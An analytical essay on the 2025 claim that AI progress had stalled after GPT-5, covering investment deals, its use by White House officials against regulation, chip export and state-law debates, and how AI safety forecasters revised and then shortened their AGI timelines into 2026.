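OpenAI, whose model had started the argument, made the largest spending commitments. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. Later that month Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company built data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI signed agreements with AMD and Broadcom in October, and one with Amazon for $38 billion in November. In October it also completed the share sale it had been negotiating in August, at the $500 billion valuation it had hoped for. By March 2026, according to Reuters, investors valued the company at $852 billion.

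In early November Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. The company's annualised revenue was then heading for about $20 billion. Some of the deals were also circular, since Nvidia would give money to a customer that would spend much of it on Nvidia's chips. This could alarm even people who thought AI was still progressing. Altman himself still expected some of the industry's money to be wasted. O'Brien (2025), in *Sam Altman on AI bubble*, quotes him on 3 October as saying that people sometimes "make some dumb capital allocations".

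Some plans did run into trouble, but reportedly for other reasons. In December the investment firm Blue Owl declined to finance a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle was developing for OpenAI. The *Financial Times* linked this to lenders' concerns about Oracle's debts, and Oracle said the project would go ahead with another partner. In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI had stalled because people inside Nvidia were concerned about OpenAI's lack of business discipline and the strength of its competitors, Google and Anthropic. No prominent cancellation is known to have resulted from the claim that AI progress had stalled, though a smaller company may have quietly dropped a project because of it.

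## How the claim was used in Washington and in arguments about regulation

Investors mostly ignored the claim that AI had stalled, but people in Washington quickly began using it. On 9 August 2025, two days after the GPT-5 launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". (Doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.) Before the end of the month, his colleague Sriram Krishnan had gone further and declared the idea of imminent AGI more or less refuted.

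### What Sacks and Krishnan said

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces Sacks's post. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five American companies in close competition, no monopoly, and plenty of room for open models and start-ups. He thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself" because people still had to give the models goals and check their work.

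In the post, Sacks praised "strong improvement" in the quality and price of the leading models, so he was rejecting claim 1, that capabilities had stopped improving. The post does not mention GPT-5 by name, and Sacks wrote that the situation could change. Cowen, the economist who had praised GPT-5 at its launch, endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution. He thought GPT-5 was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. Their view is closest to claim 4, that AGI was not coming soon.

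Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, was less careful. In late August he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI "has been a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *AI’s child safety failures are becoming unignorable* quotes this without qualification. The longer quotation in Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) shows that Krishnan presented it as his opinion and promised to write about it separately. As of 9 September, the only reason Mowshowitz had heard from him was GPT-5.

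Mowshowitz found the remark reasonable if "imminent" meant within the next six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some indication of what OpenAI had ready. But it indicated little about the next five years. He also noted that Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, had just predicted that robots would replace all of Amazon's factory workers and drivers before 2030. Mowshowitz thought this almost impossible without superintelligence, and wondered whether Sacks and Krishnan would say that events had already disproved that prediction too.

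### From slow progress to no regulation

Neither official set out a complete argument against regulation in these posts, but their remarks suggest one:

1. No company is pulling away from the others, so rapid self-improvement is not happening.
2. Without rapid self-improvement, an AI catastrophe is remote.
3. Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe therefore cost more than they save.
4. The government should instead help American companies win as much of the world market as they can.

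Step 1 was true in August 2025, as far as outsiders could tell. But few of the people Sacks was criticising had expected a take-off by then. Even *AI 2027* describes companies still competing closely at that point. Suppose someone gives a take-off before 2030 a 30% chance, and thinks close competition in August 2025 is 90% likely if the take-off is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Seeing close competition should lower their estimate to about 29%. Mowshowitz compares Krishnan's reasoning to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great war is growing, and concluding in 1911 that the danger has passed.

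Close competition is also a poor guide to who will win. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) points out that Google came to dominate web search after the industry already seemed well established. The public also might not see a take-off begin. Lovely argued in Obsolete that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a strong incentive to keep this secret and use the system itself. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI policy, expected by the time he joined OpenAI in 2026 that companies would make the most important decisions about self-improvement before any public release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

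Step 2 is weaker, because some catastrophes don't require self-improvement. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it never improved again. Sacks hoped that more American companies would release open models, which he thought offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safety features. In August OpenAI released open models after concluding that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. Lovely objected that a long series of marginal increases could end with a model that helps someone start a pandemic, and that nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. Slow progress would only delay this.

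Sacks worried mostly about the danger that a single company or government will control the most powerful AI, and the several strong competitors he described do reduce it. But they may increase the danger that companies release unsafe models, since a company that delays a model for safety reasons will lose customers to four others.

Step 3 depends on the rule. A rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

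where p is the chance of a catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose p is 2%, r is one tenth and L is $10 trillion. The rule is then worth up to $20 billion. If news of a slowdown halves p, the rule is still worth up to $10 billion. A requirement to publish safety plans that costs companies $1 billion passes the test both times, whereas a restriction that costs $15 billion passes the first time and fails the second. So a real slowdown would weaken the case for expensive rules, such as a long pause in development, and do little to the case for cheap ones.

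A defender of Sacks could say that slower progress also gives legislators time. If dangerous systems are fifteen years away, it may be wise to wait until people know what the dangers are and then write a better law. I think this is the most persuasive version of the argument, at least for detailed technical standards, which go out of date quickly. It is less persuasive for rules that make companies report accidents or disclose what they have tested, because legislators need that information to write the better law.

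Some people who expected slow progress did not want a different policy. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Thane Ruthenis wrote that he was surer than ever that language models would not lead to AGI. He still put the chance that they would transform or destroy the world at about 20%, and thought policy should stay largely the same. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that expecting AGI in 15 years rather than six makes little difference to what people should do. But he thought a big change in the chance of full automation of AI research within three years, say from 20% to 50%, should matter. By that standard, a bad enough GPT-5 could have justified a change of policy, but the actual model was close to the trend.

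Krishnan supplied step 4. In late August he complained that traditional Washington thinking about technology focused purely on "control" and "risk", and wrote that "we need to maximize marketshare". In mid-September he told a conference that market share would decide the race, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) adds that he meant share of the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and wanted most of the world to use the American one.

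This step does depend on how powerful one expects AI to become. If AI is an ordinary product, selling chips to a rival country brings in money and keeps that country's developers dependent on American suppliers, but if AI is a decisive technology and chips are the main thing needed to build it, the sale helps the rival build it. Mowshowitz took the second view and argued that it matters who owns and uses the computing power, not who manufactured it. But whether to sell chips abroad has little to do with safety rules at home, because a government could pursue market share and still require its companies to test their models.

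### The mood in Washington

Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote in August that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. He didn't think it had. He described a typical acquaintance whose employer forbade one chatbot and who used only a different one at home, because it was the first they had tried. Such a person had little basis for judging whether the newest model was better than its rivals.

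Kasten's report shows that the story had reached Washington within about a week. But it only describes his own conversations and doesn't show that any official changed a decision. Lovely thought the story was becoming entrenched among the elite and would have real consequences. Mowshowitz blamed the people in Washington who cared most about market share, for whom a failed GPT-5 was very convenient. He feared that the government would stop preparing for AGI.

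Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* presented this as ironic, because Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that releasing models gradually would give people and institutions time to adjust. GPT-4, o1 and o3 had done roughly that, but GPT-5 gave officials the impression that there was less to adjust to. Transformer said the worst result of the launch might be a false sense of security in people like Sacks. Lovely suspected that gradual release itself was a flawed strategy, because the public quickly gets used to each small step and dismisses it, no matter how much progress the steps add up to.

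### The same disappointment as a reason for more rules

Not everyone who thought GPT-5 had failed wanted less regulation. On 21 August 2025, the consultant Said Kaymakci published an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*. He had once worried that too many rules would hand the lead to China, but he now wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a federal board with the power to pause or recall dangerous systems.

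He argues that the government should step in whether AGI is far away or close. If AGI is far away, OpenAI has misled investors, and much of the stock market depends on a promise the company can't keep. If AGI is close, a company that can't launch a chatbot without chaos is about to control the most powerful technology in history.

Kaymakci suggests that Altman's claims may come close to securities fraud, but a wrong forecast is fraud only if the forecaster knew better, and he offers no evidence that Altman did. He also wrongly treats the launch as proof of a plateau. His most practical proposals don't depend on either mistake. He wants companies to give notice before they withdraw a model, and clear rules on who pays when a sudden change breaks a customer's work. The removal of GPT-4o was a reason to consider such rules regardless of the pace of AI progress.

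### Did GPT-5 change the policy on chips?

The stall narrative is more likely to have influenced the decision on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China than any other decision. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It is much worse than the company's best chips at training models, but still very good at running them. In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for these sales, which effectively stopped them.

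Lovely wrote that Trump's decision to allow the sales came shortly after Sacks's post. Heikkilä and colleagues told the story in the same order in the *Financial Times*. They described suspicions of a slowdown as "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy", presented the post as a sign that the prevailing view was changing, and wrote that Trump struck a new deal with Nvidia soon afterwards. The order of events was different:

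| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to license H20 sales to China |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 6 August | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meets Trump |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 8 August | The Commerce Department begins to issue H20 licences |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
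| 10–11 August | News of the revenue-sharing deal appears, and Trump confirms it |

The government had promised to allow the sales about three weeks before GPT-5 was released, so disappointment with the model could not have prompted that promise. Only the revenue-sharing deal became public after Sacks's post. Under that deal, Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their receipts from these chip sales to China. Lovely and the *Financial Times* seem to have treated the two decisions as one.

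GPT-5 is also an unlikely cause of the revenue-sharing deal. Transformer reported that the White House's technology policy staff had apparently not vetted the deal and that some officials were considering resigning over it. Skepticism about AGI does not explain why the government should take 15% of the revenue. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #129* (2025) that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, an objection that applies however fast AI is progressing.

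Mowshowitz argued that "causation doesn't run backwards in time". The administration had agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates in May, and Sacks had talked about market share for months. Other evidence supports him. Ball, the main author of the Action Plan, says in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that in late April his draft was already about 75% similar to the published text. Michael Kratsios, another White House official, also promoted American AI exports before the launch, in a speech to Asian and Pacific ministers. *Reflections on "Accelerating American Exports"* (2025) discussed the speech on 5 August.

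A belief that AGI was far off may still have shaped the policy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told the *Financial Times* that the push to export American AI probably reflected a different view of how likely a sudden take-off was. Ball, who left the White House in August, said that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". If they thought so while he worked there, they had mostly formed that view before GPT-5, and its launch gave them a new argument for it.

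The looser controls had other causes too. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes them to American technology companies seeking sales abroad, and to signs that the earlier restrictions had encouraged Chinese innovation. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, also name China's rapid progress as a reason for the wider change of policy, although they work for an investment firm that stood to gain from the change. GPT-5 could have made later decisions easier, such as Trump's openness in mid-August to selling China a weakened version of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chip, but nobody has produced a document or first-hand account showing that it did.

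### State laws and the attempt to override them

A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. The AI industry and the White House wanted Congress to do this so companies would not have to follow fifty sets of rules. This campaign also began before GPT-5. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and on 23 July Trump called for pre-emption in his speech on the Action Plan.

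Ball supported some form of pre-emption but thought companies would have to offer a lot in return. In an interview after leaving the White House, he called it "complete insanity" to expect pre-emption and protection from lawsuits in exchange for publishing a few safety documents.

Politicians that August were responding mostly to harm to children. A lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had helped a 16-year-old kill himself, and Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta, and 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies. In Transformer's view, concern for children also largely explains why Senator Marsha Blackburn went back and forth on the moratorium. These concerns did not depend on any view about AGI, because the chatbots of 2025 were already capable enough to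 cause the harm.

In California the main dispute was over SB 53, a bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it. Politico reported that OpenAI also wrote to Newsom, suggesting that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed agreements including the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's argument was about duplicate rules, and its merit doesn't depend on how quickly models are improving.

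Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, when talk of a stall was still common. New York's similar RAISE Act had passed the legislature in June, and lobbyists were spending $41,000 a month to defeat it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The claim that progress had stalled did not stop either act. It may have influenced their text or given some legislators a reason to vote no, but only the records of the hearings and negotiations could settle that. The opposition also had other sources of strength. In August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who would oppose strict AI rules.

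### What the officials said in 2026

Sacks kept attacking the people he had called doomers. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he warned that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism (Fortune, 2026). That August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026), referring to the office that issues driving licences, which many Americans regard as the model of a slow bureaucracy. These complaints don't depend on AI progress being slow, since someone could oppose licensing and still expect superintelligence next year.

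Krishnan's account of progress later changed. He left the White House in the summer of 2026, and on 28 July he told the lawyer John Quinn that "we are riding this exponent" and that models would keep getting better faster. *Inside White House AI Policy*, the interview on Law, disrupted, also covers the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Krishnan said the government had felt caught by surprise and wanted time to protect banks, power plants and water systems. He defended an arrangement in which companies show the government their most capable hacking models a few days before release.

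When Quinn asked whether the administration had flip-flopped, Krishnan denied it, saying that the Action Plan had recognised such risks from the beginning and that the government would still never create a licensing system or make companies wait months for approval. He also remained hostile to foreign regulation. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the administration, records that he had attacked the European Union's AI Act at a summit in India earlier that year.

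He therefore still opposed licensing after greatly changing what he said about the speed of progress, which suggests that his opposition had never depended much on GPT-5. He made an exception for a danger that models had already demonstrated, not for the runaway self-improvement that Sacks had dismissed. He did not return to his remark about imminent AGI, and Quinn did not ask him about it.

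## How people working on AI safety revised their forecasts

Many of the people Sacks called doomers pushed their forecasts later in 2025, although they rejected claim 1, that capabilities had stopped improving or were improving much more slowly. These positions are consistent, because someone who had thought progress might speed up would push their forecast later if it continued at the same pace.

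### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt set out this kind of reasoning in detail in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). At the start of the year he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, especially on programming tasks whose results a program can check. Companies might greatly expand reinforcement learning and get some very large training runs to work well, which could have produced a model with a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. Reaching that from o3's 94 minutes would have taken more than two doublings in under four months.

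GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt had predicted 2 hours 45 minutes just before the launch, so the result can't have surprised him much, but the leap he had thought possible now looked unlikely. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, which made progress roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. He added that o3 might account for the whole difference, if it was a single jump and progress then returned to roughly the old pace.

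His forecast was for the full automation of AI research and development, when AI could do all the work of building better AI:

| Fully automated AI research by | His estimate at the start of 2025 | His estimate in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The first estimate fell by almost half and the second hardly moved. A simplified calculation with invented inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose that in January he gave the very fast path a 25% chance. On that path, the chance of full automation was 55% by 2029 and 65% by 2033. On the steady path, it was 15% by 2029 and 45% by 2033. His overall estimates would then have been:

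by 2029: 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%

by 2033: 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 45% = 50%

By August the faster progress had not happened, and the forecast had fallen to 15% for the earlier date and 45% for 2033. Someone who believed that progress had stalled would have cut the 2033 figure heavily too, because eight years would not be long enough without further progress.

Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Reaching a month of full-time work, which is about 400 times as long, would take 8.6 doublings, or four years at that rate. Horizons would have to double every 96 days to get there by the start of 2028, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he thought AI would probably need more than another year to take over all research engineering and perhaps 3 to 18 months after that to do the rest of the research, which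 made the start of 2029 a very tight deadline.

He also saw a reason to revise his forecast in the other direction. If GPT-4 had been near the top of an S-curve, progress should have been slowing by 2025. Progress wasn't slowing, so he had more reason to trust that the trend would hold until 2033, but he thought the lack of acceleration mattered more.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap product more than an impressive one. OpenAI probably did consider the cost of running GPT-5, but Greenblatt was relying on several large training runs that year, none of which had produced a very large jump.

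### The AI 2027 group's new dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, broadly agreed with Greenblatt's post and put his median for AGI at the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects the medians he and Eli Lifland gave over several years. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

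| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates back by two to four years in nine months, but they started at different times and for different reasons. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, though he suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. He had therefore accepted part of claim 2 six months before GPT-5. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, also before the launch. He attributed the change to corrections to the group's model and to "downlift", apparently meaning METR's finding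 that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

On 31 December the group published a new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares with the old one. With Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder was five years later than before. With every input at its median, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Anyone who saw only those dates might reasonably have concluded that AI had badly disappointed the group in 2025. The group's own breakdown of the delay gives a different picture:

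| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly at the leading company | 1 year |
| Progress also depends on compute for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

Slower growth in 80% time horizons than the group had expected accounted for only 0.6 of those five years. The rest came from corrections and from new assumptions about things like how fast companies would expand.

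The largest correction was for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take longer. Suppose a team needs one month for its first improvement, two for the second and four for the third. If AI doubles the team's speed just before the third, that one takes two months, the same as the second, so the AI only keeps the pace from falling. In the old model, doubling the effect of a company's research effort doubled the rate at which its software improved for as long as the help lasted. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much the AI systems of the next few years would speed up research.

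Kokotajlo rejected the idea of a wall, writing that deep learning had hit walls only as Godzilla does, by smashing through them. He thought it plausible that AI was limited by its lack of continual learning and by the large number of examples it needs, but he wasn't sure that companies had to fix either problem before AI could transform their research. He denied that a slowdown had already happened, but thought one was more likely than not in the next year or two because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

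The new model's dates were later than his intuitions suggested, and he mostly deferred to the model. He kept the same median but widened the range around it, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050.

### What the newspapers made of it

*The Guardian* reported the new model in January 2026 under the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which Briefly reproduces. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, describes Kokotajlo as having "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

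The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January that *The Guardian* and several other papers had made substantial errors. It said they had implied that the group was once confident about 2027, and had compared the old most likely year with a new median, although the most likely year can be much earlier than the median. It said they had also mistaken the default date on the group's website, which came from Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's view.

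The Independent presented Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* as his explanation of the new forecast. But according to the group's own list, he made the remark in November, more than a month before the group published the model.

Newspapers were right that Kokotajlo now expected AGI later, but he had not abandoned his forecast. Compared like for like, his median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. His group was partly to blame for the misleading impression, because it had put a year in the title of its story and, as it admitted, had not reported its old medians very prominently.

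### A wider shift

An expert quoted in the *Guardian* article said that many people had pushed their forecasts back as they realised how "jagged" AI was, meaning it could be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026, according to Wiblin.

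Under Metaculus's unusual definition, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person using text, images and sound. It must also do well on a broad test of academic knowledge, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system that could do every office job but had no robotic hands would not count, so forecasters might move the date because of news about robots. The series is therefore only a rough guide to what they thought of language models.

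Wiblin begins his explanation of the shift with the hope that skills learned on checkable tasks would spread to everything else. A senior employee of an AI company told him that he had lengthened his own forecast when this didn't happen, because such a spread had been one plausible route to very rapid gains. Greenblatt had reasoned the same way about an 8-hour horizon.

Wiblin cites a study of predictions made at the start of 2025 by people who were fairly bullish about AI. On average, they were about right on benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue, predicting an annualised $16 billion for three leading companies that reached $30 billion. If test scores came out roughly as predicted, people must have moved their dates mainly because they now drew different conclusions from the scores, particularly about how soon AI could do whole jobs.

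A two-year delay could also lead to a much longer one. Wiblin points out that AI companies were growing partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. At current rates, AI would use a huge share of all three by about 2032, and later growth would have to wait for new factories. If AGI had not arrived by then, the remaining steps could take much longer.

### Credibility and the case for precaution

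Some critics thought the forecasts with the shortest timelines had harmed the cause of AI safety. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but ended up accelerating it, partly because they accepted the industry's hype too readily. This is plausible, since investors who hear that AI will soon be immensely powerful may see a chance to get rich, and governments may fear coming second. Marcus calls the result an own goal against humanity, so he objects to the forecasts, not to the aim of making AI safe.

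Naming a date also makes a forecast easier for opponents to attack. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes *AI 2027* as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The forecasts published with the story were far less certain, but few people will remember an 80% range as well as the title.

Other advocates sounded more alarmed than before. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, which *The Atlantic* published two weeks after GPT-5 came out, quotes several of them (Wong, 2025). Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said "We've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards, and that all he could do now was raise the alarm. He had changed his priorities because he thought there was too little time for research, whereas someone who believed that AI had stalled might have expected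 more time. Max Tegmark said AI was two years away from something people could lose control of. He was taking a considerable risk with his reputation, because that warning will be easy to check in August 2027.

In December, *MIT Technology Review* ran a set of articles on "hype correction". For one of them, Garrison Lovely interviewed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the policy researcher Helen Toner, Kokotajlo, Stuart Russell and others. His article begins by calling it "a weird time to be an AI doomer", but in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* he says the interviews are about why these people were still worried. They are among the best-known advocates of AI safety and had strong reasons to defend their position in public, so the interviews are weak evidence about whether less prominent people had quietly lost interest.

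There is a good argument that the case for precaution never depended on the shortest forecasts. Greenblatt still gave full automation of AI research a 15% chance by the start of 2029. If a 25% chance of such an upheaval justifies serious preparation, a 15% chance surely justifies some. The AI Futures Project likewise wrote that its main beliefs had not changed since April: nobody could confidently predict the year AGI would arrive, it might come soon, and people should therefore prepare for it.

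In an essay that Wiblin cites, Toner argued that even "long" timelines had become short. Long-standing sceptics such as Marcus and LeCun once thought that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, but they now put it at about ten years. Wiblin thinks two years is clearly too little time to prepare for it, and that even ten would be uncomfortable.

The date affects which precautions make sense. If AGI is two years away, a new doctoral programme in AI safety will produce its first graduates too late, and governments may have time only for emergency measures. With ten years, governments could train researchers, try out rules and negotiate a treaty. People who moved their forecasts from 2028 to 2031 therefore had some reason to give slower projects more weight, even if they were just as worried about the outcome.

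### The reversal of 2026

The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2 April 2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

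Kokotajlo and Lifland gave several reasons for revising their forecasts. METR had revised its task suite, and time horizons grew faster on the new version. New models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Both men had previously thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months of its release.

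Kokotajlo's change rested partly on judgement. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if horizons double every four months. This would be about a third of his total shift, though his model also lets growth accelerate, which would make the effect smaller.

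In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt said his forecast dates were close to Lifland's. Another reader asked him whether he now expected AGI sooner than he had at the start of 2025, before any of the disappointments.

In March, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that a fairly fast take-off might start very soon. In the statement, which Wiblin quotes, Christiano placed events at about the 90th percentile of his forecasts from 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning that AI had advanced about as fast as in the fastest tenth of the futures he had imagined. "We no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon," he wrote, and he considered forecasts of one to four years consistent with existing trends. An early date is not necessarily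 likely just because the available tests can no longer rule it out, and Christiano himself described the situation as "flying blind".

In his second account, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin called the first perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. Revenue had soared, Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research, and long reasoning cost less than he had feared. But AI remained bad at messy work. For example, the bank balance of an AI-run café in Stockholm had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. METR's time horizons had doubled every four months, as he had expected, so this did not change his forecast.

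Overall, he shortened his forecast for fully automated AI research by about a year. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" to see it in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He still thought it might take until the mid-2030s.

He had also become more favourable to slowing AI development. In 2023 he had decided not to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause, but he now thought the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the drawbacks. In his case, shorter forecasts did strengthen the argument for a particular precaution.

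By 26 July 2026, the Metaculus forecast had moved earlier, to October 2032, according to the site's own list of questions. That reversed a little under half of the previous year's delay. The predicted wait shortened by more than the date moved, because time had also passed. It was about six and a half years at the start of 2025, almost eight in January 2026 and a little over six in July.

In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added two new ways of estimating them, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second is simple enough to do by hand. If U is the number of times faster programmers work with AI, and U − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

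months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present U of 2, a required U of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Starting from 1.2, the upper end of METR's latest measurements, would make the date a year later, and starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would make it eight months earlier.

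All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, and the group conceded that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. The group also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from its estimate of 65% in April, though it had dropped some old predictions from the comparison since April.

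The August update also changed what the dates mean. Before then, it was unclear whether the forecasts accounted for governments slowing AI down, and some forecasters had assumed no such slowdown. Each date is now an estimate of when a milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible.

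## The releases of November 2025 to February 2026 and the change of mood

In 2026, some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, after many programmers had changed their minds about AI agents the previous December. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released new leading models within 23 days, and by the holidays many people who had found agents too unreliable in October were giving them whole projects. Test results from those months show continued improvement, but little sign of the sudden jump that programmers described.

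### The five releases

The table gives each model's score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and its 50% time horizon, including a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. It also gives each model's best score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of Chollet's visual puzzles.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Time horizon (corrected) | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | 3.7 hours | 31.1% |
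| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 4.9 hours | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 152.0 | 5.9 hours | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | – | 12.0 hours | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | – | 5.8 hours | – |

For comparison, GPT-5 had scored 150 on the index and 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Before the correction, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon on the revised tasks at 3.6 hours.

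The top score on Epoch AI's index was flat in autumn 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, whose gains it credited partly to better pretraining. The model scored 4 points higher than GPT-5, which had been released 103 days earlier, a rate of about 14 points a year. Scores had risen slightly faster, at 17 points a year, in the sixteen months before GPT-5, so the index showed neither a stall nor an acceleration.

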